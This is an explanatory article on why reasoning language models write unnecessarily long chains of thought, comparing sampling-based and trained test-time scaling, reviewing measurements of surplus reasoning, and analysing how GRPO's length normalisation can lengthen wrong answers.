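# Unnecessarily long chains of thought: sampling-based and internally trained test-time scaling

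## Two ways to spend more computation on an answer

How much text a large language model writes to answer a question depends heavily on how its developers trained it. When asked "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?", an ordinary chat model gives the sum and stops. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, put the same question to QwQ-32B-Preview, a model built to reason at length, and it wrote 901 tokens. (A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes text, usually a word or part of one.) The model reached the correct answer within the first 39 tokens, then produced twelve more solutions, all of which came to 5. In these it counted objects, subtracted to check, set up an equation, converted the numbers to binary and to Roman numerals, and considered whether modular arithmetic might change the result. A model that the paper labels DeepSeek-R1-Preview used 936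 tokens on the same question, with solutions involving apples, fingers and a number line. On average, the reasoning models used 1,953% more tokens than the ordinary ones, or roughly twenty times as many, to reach the same answer.

One deliberately trivial sum is only an anecdote. But the answer's 901 tokens were a result of training, not of a user's request or a setting.

A model's *chain of thought* is the text it writes to work through a question before giving its final answer. A *reasoning model* is one trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, Raschka (2026) cautions that "reasoning" here refers to the intermediate text and does not imply that the model reasons as people do. He also notes that reasoning models are now a standard part of new releases. Writing a long chain of thought is one form of *test-time scaling*, which means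 using more computation while a model answers to improve its answer. ("Test time" is the machine-learning term for when a finished model is in use, rather than in training.) Researchers call it *overthinking* when the added tokens do not make the answer more likely to be right. Most of the early work on overthinking concerned mathematics, but *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) also measures it on simple queries in other domains.

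### Drawing several answers and choosing one

The older way to get a better answer is to run the same model more than once, without changing it. A language model normally picks each token at random, weighted by probabilities it has computed, so the same question can lead to different answers on different runs. *Sampling-based scaling* uses this variation. The model answers the question a chosen number of times, N, without access to its other attempts, and a selection rule then turns the N answers into one. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the usual rules and the ways they go wrong.

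The simplest rule is a majority vote. A program extracts the final answer from each attempt and returns the most frequent one. If eight attempts at a word problem end in 12, 12, 15, 12, 9, 12, 15 and 12, the vote returns 12, which appears five times. Voting doesn't require a judge, but a program must be able to compare the answers, so it works much better for numbers than for essays. If the model's most common answer to a question is wrong, drawing more answers only makes the vote more likely to return that wrong answer.

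Answers don't need to be comparable if a scoring model chooses among them. In this procedure, known as best-of-N, developers train a second model to rate N candidate solutions and select the one with the highest rating. The rating only approximates correctness, and more candidates mean more chances for a bad solution to score well by accident. Accuracy can therefore fall as N rises, a result that Hariri and colleagues trace through several earlier studies. When the scorer is a language model, it may also rate an answer higher because of its length or its position in the list.

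For computer programs and some mathematics, an automatic check can select the answers instead. It runs each candidate against a set of tests and keeps those that pass. If the tests are incomplete, some wrong programs pass, and this happens more often as the number of candidates grows.

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models*, split the success of any such scheme into two parts: coverage, the chance that at least one of the answers is right, and the quality of the selection. Coverage climbs quickly. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then coverage is

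$$1-(1-p)^N$$

so a model that gets a question right only 30% of the time will produce at least one right answer in eight about 94% of the time. Whether anyone finds that answer is another matter. A vote may well miss it, since most of the eight are likely to be wrong; a reliable check would not.

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced the model o1, reports gains from drawing many answers to each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a contest exam for the strongest American high-school students, o1 scored 74% with one answer per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 answers, and 93% when a learned scorer chose among 1,000. A version with further training in programming entered the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under contest rules, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. Its developers drew many candidate programs for each problem and used test cases and a learned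 scorer to choose which 50 to submit. This method scored 213 points, while choosing at random would have scored 156 on average.

### Training a model to set its own length

o1 is itself a reasoning model, so those figures combine sampling with the other form of test-time scaling, which puts the extra computation inside each single answer. In *internally trained scaling*, developers train the model to reason at length in one chain of thought and to determine for itself when the chain ends. Zhang and colleagues write this down compactly. A training procedure takes an initial model $M_0$ and a body of data that includes long multi-step reasoning, and produces a new model $M_1$. When someone puts a question to $M_1$, it passes through a series of internal states $z_1, z_2, \dots$ according to

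$$z_{t+1} = f_\theta(z_t), \qquad \text{stop}(z_t) = \pi_\theta(z_t)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The function $f_\theta$ carries the reasoning one step further, and $\pi_\theta$ is the *policy*, the rule that gives the model's next move from what it has written so far. One possible move is to halt. These expressions do not contain N. The same parameters govern how the model continues and when it stops, so training adjusts both at once.

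A model ends its chain of thought by generating a special token, to which it assigns some probability at every step. If that probability were constant, the chain would average 300 tokens at 1 in 300 and 6,000 tokens at 1 in 6,000. In real models the probability varies with the text so far, but the chain's length still results from thousands of small probabilities that nobody set by hand.

For the problem of surplus reasoning, the most important difference is how the amount of computation is set. With sampling, an operator chooses N, the number of answers, and can lower it if the bill is too high. This control is only partial, because the model still determines the length of each answer, and some schemes described by Hariri and colleagues choose N separately for each question. With internally trained scaling, the model has learned how much computation to use, so an operator who wants less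 must either impose a limit from outside or train the model again.

The learned version is still attractive because a good learned stopping rule would use few tokens on 2 + 3 and many on an olympiad problem, whereas a fixed N of 64 means generating 64 answers to each. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described its reasoning models, presents this as an advantage over majority voting because its model uses fewer tokens on simple tasks and more on complex ones. The same passage acknowledges that the model still overthinks some simpler questions.

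If a model can answer a question in 300 tokens, sampling eight answers uses 2,400 tokens. A single chain of thought of 6,000 tokens uses two and a half times as many, enough for twenty sampled answers. The difference in waiting time is larger. The model can generate the eight answers in parallel, so the user waits for about 300 tokens, but it has to generate the tokens of a single chain one after another, which takes twenty times as long.

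Tokens late in a long chain take somewhat more computation than early ones, because the model relates each new token to all the earlier ones. The eight short answers involve about 8 × 300²/2 = 360,000 such pairs, and the long chain involves 6,000²/2 = 18 million, or fifty times as many. Processing these pairs is a modest part of the work at these lengths, so the ratio of total computation is still much closer to 2.5 than to 50. Sampling can also take a lot of computation. Sixty-four answers of 300 tokens total 19,200 tokens, more than three times the long chain, and a scoring model adds more work. These counts don't show which approach gets more questions right for the same amount of computation.

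### How training shapes the length

Developers teach a model to write long chains of thought mainly by two methods, and often use both.

*Supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to imitate examples. Developers collect questions with worked solutions and adjust the model so that each token of a solution becomes more probable given the text before it. The model learns the style of the examples as well as their content. If the examples include a check of every result, the model will tend to check its results too, and if they run to thousands of tokens before the closing marker, it will learn to produce the marker after a similar length. Many of the long examples come from other reasoning models, a practice called distillation. DeepSeek used distillation to make a family of smaller reasoning models from 800,000 examples.

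The examples can also encourage brevity. DeepSeek began training R1 on a small set of worked solutions, for which its engineers preferred chains of thought that included reflection and verification. But someone at the company had evidently noticed the problem of unnecessary length, because *DeepSeek-R1* also describes a separate effort to generate concise solutions to sums like 1 + 1. One of the example solutions used to guide this effort works out 5 + 4 in three sentences.

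*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* has no worked solutions to imitate. The model makes its own attempts at a question, and an automatic check gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Each complete attempt is a *rollout*. Say the correct answer to some question is 12, and the model produces four rollouts:

| Rollout | Length in tokens | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
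|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 12 | 1 | +1 |
| B | 900 | 12 | 1 | +1 |
| C | 400 | 15 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 3,000 | 9 | 0 | −1 |

The last column holds the *advantage*, which measures how much better or worse a rollout did than expected. In DeepSeek's method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the expected reward is the average for the group of rollouts on the same question (here 0.5). The advantage is the rollout's reward minus this average, divided by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread (here also 0.5). Training then makes the tokens of A and B somewhat more probable and the tokens of C and D somewhat less. If only one of the four had been right, its advantage would have been about +1.7 and that of the others about −0.6 each, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns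 nothing from the question.

Rollouts A and B receive the same advantage, although B took four and a half times as many tokens, because the reward does not depend on length. Every token in a rollout also receives the same advantage. If B had reached 12 by its two-hundredth token and spent the other 700 checking, each checking token would get as much credit as each solving token. So this kind of training does not penalize unnecessary reasoning, but that alone would not make answers grow longer over time. They would grow only if longer rollouts were right more often or something in the training calculation favored length.

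### A rising curve and two readings of it

Reasoning models became widely known when OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024. The company reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily both with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking per question. It did not publish the method and showed users only a summary of each chain of thought. In January 2025, DeepSeek released reasoning models that anyone could download, along with a fairly full account of their training. This difference in openness is a large part of why public evidence on the causes of long reasoning comes mostly from open models.

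DeepSeek trained one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, meaning one trained only to continue text, without any supervised fine-tuning. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each using 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. The reward depended on whether the answer was correct and whether the output followed a required format, and it had no term for length. Accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The average answer grew longer throughout training, until the model was writing hundreds to thousands of tokens per question.

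*DeepSeek-R1* interprets this curve as a growing ability to reason. In its account, the model learned by itself that harder thinking takes more time, and the added time led to new habits such as reflecting on a step or trying another approach. As evidence, the paper reports that words like "wait", "verify" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and surged after step 8,000.

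The results partly support this reading. Accuracy and length rose together, and accuracy on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, went from about 55% to about 90%. But the curve is weaker evidence than the paper suggests. It averages over the training questions without separating easy from hard. Accuracy on the easier levels of MATH reached 90 to 95% early and stayed there, so any tokens added on such questions after that point could have improved accuracy only slightly. The paper also attributes the growth solely to the model's own adaptation, yet it reports that both length and accuracy jumped because the developers doubled the maximum length of a rollout at step 8,200, from 32,768 tokens to 65,536. A setting that people changed therefore contributed to at least one stretch of the curve. The surge in "wait" is hard to interpret because it happened at about the same time.

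Within two months, *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that part of the growth may instead be a by-product of GRPO. By their analysis, the method spreads the penalty for a wrong rollout over all its tokens. Each token is therefore penalised less in a long wrong answer than in a short one, so wrong answers tend to get longer during training. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues also examined DeepSeek's base model and found the supposedly new habits already there. Before any reinforcement learning, it would write "Aha" and "wait", and it broke off one answer about Pascal's triangle with "Wait, I'm overthinking." R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its answers were not reliably more accurate when it did.

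DeepSeek's own paper indirectly gives the rival reading some support. It compares GRPO with an older training method, PPO, and notes that PPO's penalty for drifting from the starting model may also penalise length, and so keep answers from growing. If one technical choice can hold length down, another can presumably push it up. However, *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) judges the effect in GRPO to be minor when right and wrong rollouts roughly balance, as it says they generally do within a training step. Answers also do not always grow steadily. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) survey studies in which answers first shrank during reinforcement learning and lengthened only later, a pattern that a constant bias towards length would not produce by itself.

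The two readings are compatible, and Liu and colleagues offer theirs only as a partial explanation, but they lead to different predictions. If the added length is the reasoning ability, training that limits length should reduce accuracy. If much of the added length is a by-product, correcting the arithmetic should shorten the answers, especially wrong ones, and leave accuracy about the same.

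## How much of a finished model's reasoning is surplus

Researchers can measure surplus reasoning in a finished model without determining how training produced it. But they need to see the full chain of thought, so most use open models.

### Counting the solutions in a chain

Chen and colleagues posted their paper in December 2024 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. They defined a *solution* as any stretch of a model's output that states an answer, and used another language model, Llama-3.3-70B, to divide each output into successive solutions. They did this for QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on three sets of mathematics questions: ASDIV (elementary-school word problems), GSM8K (somewhat harder word problems) and MATH500 (500 high-school competition problems in five levels of difficulty).

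Most outputs contained two to four solutions. When an output contained the correct answer, it appeared in the first solution more than 92% of the time, or more than 85% according to Chen and colleagues' conference poster. The first solution usually took up less than 60% of the output's tokens. For QwQ on ASDIV, it averaged 287 tokens, or 39% of the output.

To turn this into a score, they defined *outcome efficiency*:

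$$\text{outcome efficiency} = \frac{1}{N}\left(s_1\,\frac{c_1}{T_1} + \dots + s_N\,\frac{c_N}{T_N}\right)$$

Here N is the number of questions in the test, $T_i$ is the number of tokens the model wrote on question i, and $c_i$ is the number it had written when it first reached the correct answer. The factor $s_i$ is 1 if any solution in the output is correct and 0 otherwise.

In a hypothetical example, a model writes a chain of 1,000 tokens on a question whose answer is 12. It gets 15 at token 150, finds a mistake and gets 12 at token 400, repeats the same method by token 650, and confirms 12 by a different method at token 1,000. Outcome efficiency for this question is 400/1,000, or 40%, because the formula counts all tokens up to the first correct answer as efficient, including the 150 that led to 15. If the model never solves a second question, that question contributes 0, and outcome efficiency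 averages 20% over the two.

A companion measure, *process efficiency*, is the share of an output's tokens that belong to solutions using a strategy new to that output, whether or not those solutions are correct. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o group the solutions by strategy. In the invented chain, only the solution between tokens 400 and 650 repeats an earlier strategy, so process efficiency is 75%. For QwQ's 901-token output on 2 + 3, the earlier measure is 4.3% and process efficiency is 35.8%.

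Across the three test sets, outcome efficiency ranged from 42% to 52% for QwQ and from 46% to 51% for DeepSeek-R1. Both surplus tokens and wrong answers lower this score. Llama-3.3-70B, which writes a single solution, scored only 75% on MATH500 because it got a quarter of the problems wrong. But the two reasoning models answered 93% to 97% of the questions correctly, so wrong answers explain only a few points of their shortfall, and roughly half of their tokens came after the correct answer.

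Both models wasted the most on easy questions, with efficiency scores below 50% on the easiest level of MATH500. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.6 solutions per problem on the two easiest levels and 3.9 on the two hardest, while QwQ averaged 3.7 and 3.0. Total tokens still rose with difficulty, so the models wrote more but shorter solutions on easy problems. The second solution often rechecked the first by the same method, and a new approach was more likely in the third.

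Outcome efficiency doesn't account for whether the final answer is correct. Because $s_i$ depends only on whether some solution is correct, the invented chain would still score 40% if the model had gone back to 15 as its final answer.

### The same model with thinking switched off

Another way to estimate the surplus is to compare a model's long answer with the answer it gives when it skips the chain of thought. In *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (October 2025), researchers at the University of Michigan and Google DeepMind did this for 14 models, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, on six sets of queries that a bright middle-school student could handle. Some needed a little reasoning (word problems, dates, logic puzzles), and others mainly required recalling or finding a fact. The Qwen3 models in the group allow a clean comparison because their thinking and non-thinking modes use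 the same parameters.

Thinking took five to twenty times as long on these queries. It clearly helped models with fewer than about 4 to 8 billion parameters on the simple reasoning tasks, but above that size the gain mostly shrank towards zero. It added almost nothing on the factual queries at any model size.

That threshold depends on how simple the questions are. The researchers also graded two kinds of question by difficulty, with these results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B:

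| Questions | Accuracy without thinking | Accuracy with thinking | Words without thinking | Words with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDIV, grade 1 | 97.4% | 100.0% | 47 | 320 |
| ASDIV, grade 5 | 76.0% | 90.4% | 127 | 702 |
| GSM8K | 74.8% | 91.5% | 118 | 1,022 |
| Dates, level 1 | 95.9% | 99.4% | 71 | 261 |
| Dates, level 3 | 32.2% | 52.5% | 309 | 2,486 |
| Dates, level 5 | 8.7% | 45.4% | 324 | 3,336 |

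On first-grade word problems, writing seven times as many words raised the model's accuracy by less than three points. On GSM8K, the same model gained 17 points, although it is far above the supposed threshold. But it could still answer about three-quarters of the GSM8K questions without thinking, so the extra words on those were surplus.

The GSM8K gain may also be partly due to a weak baseline. In Chen and colleagues' tests, Llama-3.3-70B, a smaller model with no long chain of thought, got 92.6% of GSM8K right using an average of 220 tokens per question. If an ordinary worked solution is enough for that score, Qwen3-235B's non-thinking answers were probably too terse, and much shorter reasoning would have given some of the benefit credited to 1,000 words of thinking.

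*Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* concludes that thinking helps only in a narrow middle range of difficulty, because hard tasks exceed what the model can represent and further thinking on them is wasted. The date questions don't support the claim about hard tasks very well. At level 5, thinking raised accuracy from 9% to 45%, the largest gain in the table, so it was useful even though the model still failed more than half the time.

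The researchers then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to split the chains of four of the larger models into steps that each contained an answer, and looked at how the answers changed. Three tended to work towards one answer and then verify it repeatedly. The fourth, Qwen3-235B, moved among several candidates and sometimes abandoned a correct one. On the level 3 date questions, it would have scored 63% if forced to answer after its eighth step, compared with 53% when it ran to the end.

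### Reasoning past a correct answer

*Harmful overthinking* is further reasoning that turns a correct intermediate answer into a wrong final one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) measured it separately from reasoning that is merely verbose. They split a model's complete chain of thought into steps at the line breaks. Before the first step and after each one, they added a phrase announcing the final answer, which forced the model to give one. *Answer emergence* is the first point at which the forced answer matches the answer key. The reasoning after that point counts as verbose if the model's own final answer is also correct, and as harmful if it is wrong.

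The tests mainly covered models that reason about images as well as text. About 10% of all questions ended in harmful overthinking. The rate ranged from 4% for the best model on a set of science diagrams to more than 20% for the worst model on competition mathematics with figures. In one case, a model correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web, then changed its answer to herring, although it had explained that herring would increase. A judge model sorted 4,842 harmful cases by type of error. Misread images and faulty logic dominated, and calculation errors were never the largest group.

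Two text-only models, Qwen3 and InternS1, more often reached the right answer and then lost it. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen3 answered 56% correctly and lost the right answer on another 22%. On AIME 2025, it answered 58% correctly and lost the right answer on another 33%. It wrote an average of 373 steps per AIME problem, although the correct answer emerged after about 30. InternS1 lost the right answer on 20% of GPQA questions and 33% of AIME problems.

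Caldarella and colleagues emphasize that stopping at answer emergence would have lifted Qwen3 from 58% to 92% on AIME. This gain equals the harmful rate by construction, since a perfect stopping rule recovers exactly the harmful cases, so it is not separate evidence. The exam also has only 30 problems. More seriously, the procedure gives a model many chances to be right. Ten independent guesses among four options would include the correct one 94% of the time, by the same formula as for coverage in repeated sampling. Forced answers at successive steps are far from independent, but a GPQA chain has more than a hundred of them, and one lucky match is enough for the model to count as having had the answer.

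Harmful overthinking was more than twice as common on free-form questions as on multiple-choice ones (24% against 11%). If lucky guesses produced most of the cases, the rate should be higher on multiple-choice questions, which are easier to guess. This is good evidence that harmful overthinking is real, though the comparison pools different benchmarks, and free-form questions may also be harder or draw longer chains. It does not show that the model had solved the problem in every harmful case, because a forced answer can match the key before the model has written down any answer of its own.

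Sometimes a model finds the right answer but keeps reasoning and never submits it. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes an AIME problem on which a small Nvidia model correctly calculated 2304 − 2025 = 279, rechecked it and got 279 again, then tried another approach and ran out of tokens.

### What sets off the extra checking

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, a paper for the ICLR 2026 conference, trace some of the reasoning that continues after a correct answer to the model's early guess. When DeepSeek-R1 must immediately say how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", it tends to answer 2. When it reasons first, it counts 3 and then questions the count in its reasoning. They hypothesize that a conflict between the immediate guess and the reasoned result prompts further rounds of checking.

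Dang and colleagues tested three models on letter counting, logic questions and AIME problems. To observe a model's initial guess, they closed the chain of thought before it began and collected 64 immediate answers per question. They then measured how far those answers were from the one the model reached by reasoning. Chains were 21% to 43% longer in the half of the questions where the guesses were further from the reasoned answer than in the other half. In the cases the researchers examined closely, the models took about equally long to reach their *first* answer whether the guess was near or far, and the difference in length came afterwards. This is evidence against the explanation that harder questions produce both bad guesses and long chains.

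They also ran two causal tests, both on a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. In one, they deleted the question from the model's input once it had produced an answer, leaving only its own working. This removed between 31% and 53% of the text after the first answer. Accuracy barely changed on the letter-counting task and rose from 37% to 47% on AIME 2025, a gain of three problems out of 30. Deleting the question removes the guess, but it also prevents the model from checking its answer against the question, which would be expected to reduce checking in any case.

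In the other, more specific test, Dang and colleagues changed the model's guess. They fine-tuned the model on 50 rephrased statements of a right or wrong letter count for a word, then asked it to count the letters in that word. As a control, they fine-tuned it on statements about other words. When the original guess was close, training on a wrong count lengthened the chain from 356 to 455 tokens and cut accuracy from 90% to 83%. When the original guess was far off, training on the right count shortened the chain from 601 to 412 tokens and raised accuracy from 67% to 77%. So the guess affects how long the model reasons, at least for a medium-sized model counting letters. It is less clear whether the guess accounts for much of the surplus elsewhere. Even when the guess and result agreed, the models did some checking after their first answer.

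*Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of the surplus is rechecking. A judge model labelled the outputs of a 32-billion-parameter distilled model as concise, too long without redundant checks, or too long because of repeated checks on something already correct, which the paper calls self-doubt. The judge labelled more than 80% of outputs too long on each of the three test sets. Self-doubt accounted for 62% of outputs on MATH-500, but only 6% on GSM8K and 14% on GSM8K-Zero, a set of trivial questions.

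Peng and colleagues take this as proof that self-doubt is a main cause of overthinking, but their figures support that only for competition problems. On the easy sets, where the proportional waste should be greatest, nearly all the surplus was of some other kind. This is in tension with Chen and colleagues' finding that models repeat solutions most on easy problems. The two studies used different models and different judges, and it is hard to tell exactly what a judge counts as "redundant", so the disagreement may come from the labeling.

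They also tested a remedy, a prompt telling the model to check first that the question contains all the information it needs, and then to answer in as few tokens as possible. Across four models, the prompt shortened answers by 37% and raised average accuracy by about three points. They attribute the improvement to the models deferring less to the user. But asking for as few tokens as possible would shorten answers by itself, and they did not test the two instructions separately. On GSM8K, the prompt increased the share of self-doubt from 6% to 17%.

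### Whether longer answers are worse

Wrong answers tend to be longer than right ones. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, drew ten answers per question from two 1.5-billion-parameter models. One of them, DeepScaleR, averaged 2,460 tokens on the MATH problems when it was right and 6,106 when it was wrong. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) reports the same pattern for Qwen3-8B on three datasets. These results alone do not show that the extra reasoning caused the errors.

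Wrong answers can be longer than right ones even if length doesn't cause the errors, because difficult questions can lead to both. Suppose a model always answers an easy question correctly in 500 tokens and always gets a hard one wrong in 5,000. Length and error are perfectly correlated across the two questions, but a shorter answer wouldn't have helped on either. Similarly, in Su and colleagues' data, questions that a model got right all ten times had the shortest answers, and questions it got wrong all ten times had the longest. The researchers also capped answers at about 8,000 tokens, so some of the long answers were probably wrong because the cap cut them off.

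Length does not reliably track difficulty either. Both models wrote less on MATH problems that neither ever solved than on those that only DeepScaleR sometimes solved. Su and colleagues see this as a sign of *underthinking*, in which a model stops reasoning, or drops a promising line of reasoning, before it solves a hard question.

Repeated attempts at the same problem give a fairer test. In July 2026, Lee and colleagues published measurements on 960 attempts by the Nvidia model, 32 at each of the 30 AIME 2024 problems. They sorted the attempts by length into five equal bands, and accuracy fell steeply from the shortest band to the longest. But the bands pool all the problems, so the shorter bands presumably contain mostly attempts at easier problems, and the drop in accuracy still reflects difficulty as well as length.

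Comparing right and wrong attempts within each length band is more informative. In the shortest band, wrong attempts recalculated numbers about three times as often as right ones (14.6 times per 100 words against 4.9). They did so about twice as often in the next band, and the gap disappeared only in the longest. Expressions of hesitation such as "wait" were about equally frequent in right and wrong attempts, so at equal length, recalculation is a better sign of failure than hesitation. This comparison still doesn't fully control for difficulty, because wrong attempts of a given length come disproportionately from harder problems.

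Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Re²*, compared attempts at the same problem, with 128 attempts per problem. They used DeepScaleR on AIME 2025 and an ordinary chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on an easier contest. Longer attempts at the same problem were less accurate, so some of the association between length and error remains when difficulty is held constant.

Wang and colleagues read through the attempts and found that long ones usually contained a serious mistake near the start, such as a wrong approach or an overcomplicated reading of the problem. To test the effect of these mistakes, they kept only the opening part of wrong attempts and had the model continue from there. For most of these attempts, keeping the first 20% was enough to make success markedly less likely than starting from scratch. This suggests that an early mistake causes both the length and the wrong answer, so cutting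 such an attempt short would save tokens without making the answer right.

The effect of length also depends on how hard the question is for the particular model. *To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared the length of each Qwen3 answer with the average length of the correct answers to the same question. Length made almost no difference on questions the models nearly always got right, apart from a slight drop in accuracy for the longest answers, and no difference on questions they nearly always got wrong. It mattered on questions they solved between a quarter and three-quarters of the time, where accuracy was highest near or slightly below the average correct length and fell off on both sides. Part of that peak may come from the method, since the average is calculated from the correct answers, which therefore tend to be close to it. The flat result for easy questions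 still fits Chen and colleagues' finding that the surplus there is mostly waste and seldom does harm.

These results are in tension with the harmful-overthinking figures. If wrong attempts go wrong early, it is odd that Qwen3 had the right answer at some point in four-fifths of its AIME failures. But the studies used different models and measured different things. Wang and colleagues estimated how likely an attempt was to succeed from a given point, while Caldarella and colleagues recorded whether a forced answer was *ever* right, which can happen even in an attempt with poor prospects.

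### Stopping without the answer key

Most of these estimates of surplus rely on answer emergence, which the model can't locate because it has no answer key. In the invented chain, it had 15 at token 150 and 12 at token 400, with nothing to mark the second as correct. If it had stopped at its first answer, it would have been wrong. By Chen and colleagues' count, the first solution was wrong in up to 8% of the cases where a correct answer appeared, or up to 15% by the poster's figure, and only further reasoning could have corrected those. A model has to do some checking after correct answers in order to catch wrong ones, so no usable stopping rule could bring the surplus to zero.

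A fairer estimate would measure how much a model could save with a stopping rule that doesn't need the answer key. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* includes a small test of one such rule on the level 3 date questions, stopping the model once it had confirmed an answer twice in a row. For Qwen3-235B, the rule halved the average output from 2,722 words to 1,315, and accuracy rose from 53% to 62%. For Qwen3-32B, it cut the output by about as much, but accuracy dropped from 84% to 69%. Waiting for a third confirmation brought that model back to 80%, at 2,463 words. The researchers adjusted the number of confirmations on the same questions they tested, so the exact figures may overstate how well the rule works. Still, the third check raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by eleven points, even though outcome efficiency would count that check as waste whenever the answer was already right.

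## How the training objective can reward length

Most explanations of why reasoning models keep writing after they reach the answer concern reinforcement learning, specifically the calculation that turns a batch of graded rollouts into parameter updates. Researchers have found several ways this calculation could lengthen answers or fail to shorten them, but they disagree about which ones matter. Two groups have made opposite changes to the same formula, both hoping to stop answers from getting longer. Some of the claims are purely arithmetical, so small numerical examples can settle part of the disagreement.

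### A reward with no price on tokens

The simplest explanation, which applies to any training method, is that a reward for correctness alone doesn't penalize extra tokens, so it favors any continuation that might make a correct answer more likely.

Suppose a model has an answer that is right with probability p, and can either stop or check it. A check corrects a wrong answer with probability c and spoils a right one with probability d. Checking then changes the expected reward by

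$$(1-p)\,c - p\,d$$

With p = 0.98, c = 0.3 and d = 0.001, the gain is about 0.005, or half a percentage point. Training on this reward favors the check equally whether it takes 700 tokens or 7,000. If each token reduced the reward by 0.00001, a 700-token check would subtract 0.007, which is more than the gain, so stopping would be better.

This explains checks that occasionally help, but not the thirteenth solution to 2 + 3. As p approaches 1, the gain shrinks to zero and the reward no longer favors either continuing or stopping. If further reasoning turns more right answers wrong than wrong answers right, the expression is negative and the reward favors stopping. So a correctness-only reward doesn't penalize length, but it encourages longer answers only where extra reasoning improves accuracy. Whether it does depends partly on the questions. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*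 reports that one vision-language model's answers shrank during training on a broad set of science questions, and grew when the training set also included harder competition mathematics.

When extra tokens carry no penalty, a model can also learn to produce meaningless text. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to a trillion parameters by reinforcement learning without human-written solutions. In one trial, the required format did not specify how an output should end, and the model began to add endless garbled text after its answer. They prevented this by giving credit only to outputs that ended properly.

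Reinforcement learning has a standard way to penalize delay, a discount factor γ that multiplies the reward once for every step before it arrives. At γ = 0.9999, a right answer after 5,000 tokens would be worth 0.61 instead of 1. In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) note that developers of language models commonly set γ to 1, which means no discount. Fatemi and colleagues advise against lowering it, because the reward on a problem that needs a long solution could become too small to learn from.

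### Dividing by length

The explanation from Liu and colleagues concerns one factor in GRPO's formula. Leaving aside an optional penalty for drifting from the starting model, GRPO adjusts the parameters to increase

$$J_{\text{GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big)\right]$$

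N is the number of rollouts for a question, $|o_i|$ is the length of rollout i in tokens, and $A_i$ is its advantage. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of token t in rollout i under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated the rollout. Clipping keeps each update small by removing any benefit from moving the ratio much away from 1 in the direction the advantage favors. At the start of an update every ratio is 1, so each token of rollout i has weight $A_i/|o_i|$.

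Liu and colleagues argue that the division by $|o_i|$ should not be there. If you start from the goal of maximizing expected reward and work out how to change the parameters, you get a plain sum over tokens. Their correction, which they call Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), removes the division by length and also the division of the advantage by the group's standard deviation:

$$J_{\text{Dr. GRPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\tilde A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\tilde A_i\big)\right], \qquad \tilde A_i = R_i - \text{mean}(R)$$

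The code divides the sum by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, which keeps the numbers manageable and scales every rollout equally.

The example has four rollouts for one question: a short and a long correct answer, and a short and a long wrong answer. The table omits that constant and the factor 1/N.

| Rollout | GRPO advantage | GRPO weight per token | GRPO weight per answer | Dr. GRPO weight per token | Dr. GRPO weight per answer |
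|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 100 tokens | +1 | +0.01 | +1 | +0.5 | +50 |
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1 | +0.001 | +1 | +0.5 | +500 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −1 | −0.01 | −1 | −0.5 | −50 |
| Wrong, 1,000 tokens | −1 | −0.001 | −1 | −0.5 | −500 |

When one wrong answer is ten times as long as another, GRPO penalizes each token of the longer one only a tenth as much, so Liu and colleagues predict that wrong answers will get longer during training. Right answers should get shorter, because GRPO reinforces each token of a short right answer more strongly than each token of a long one.

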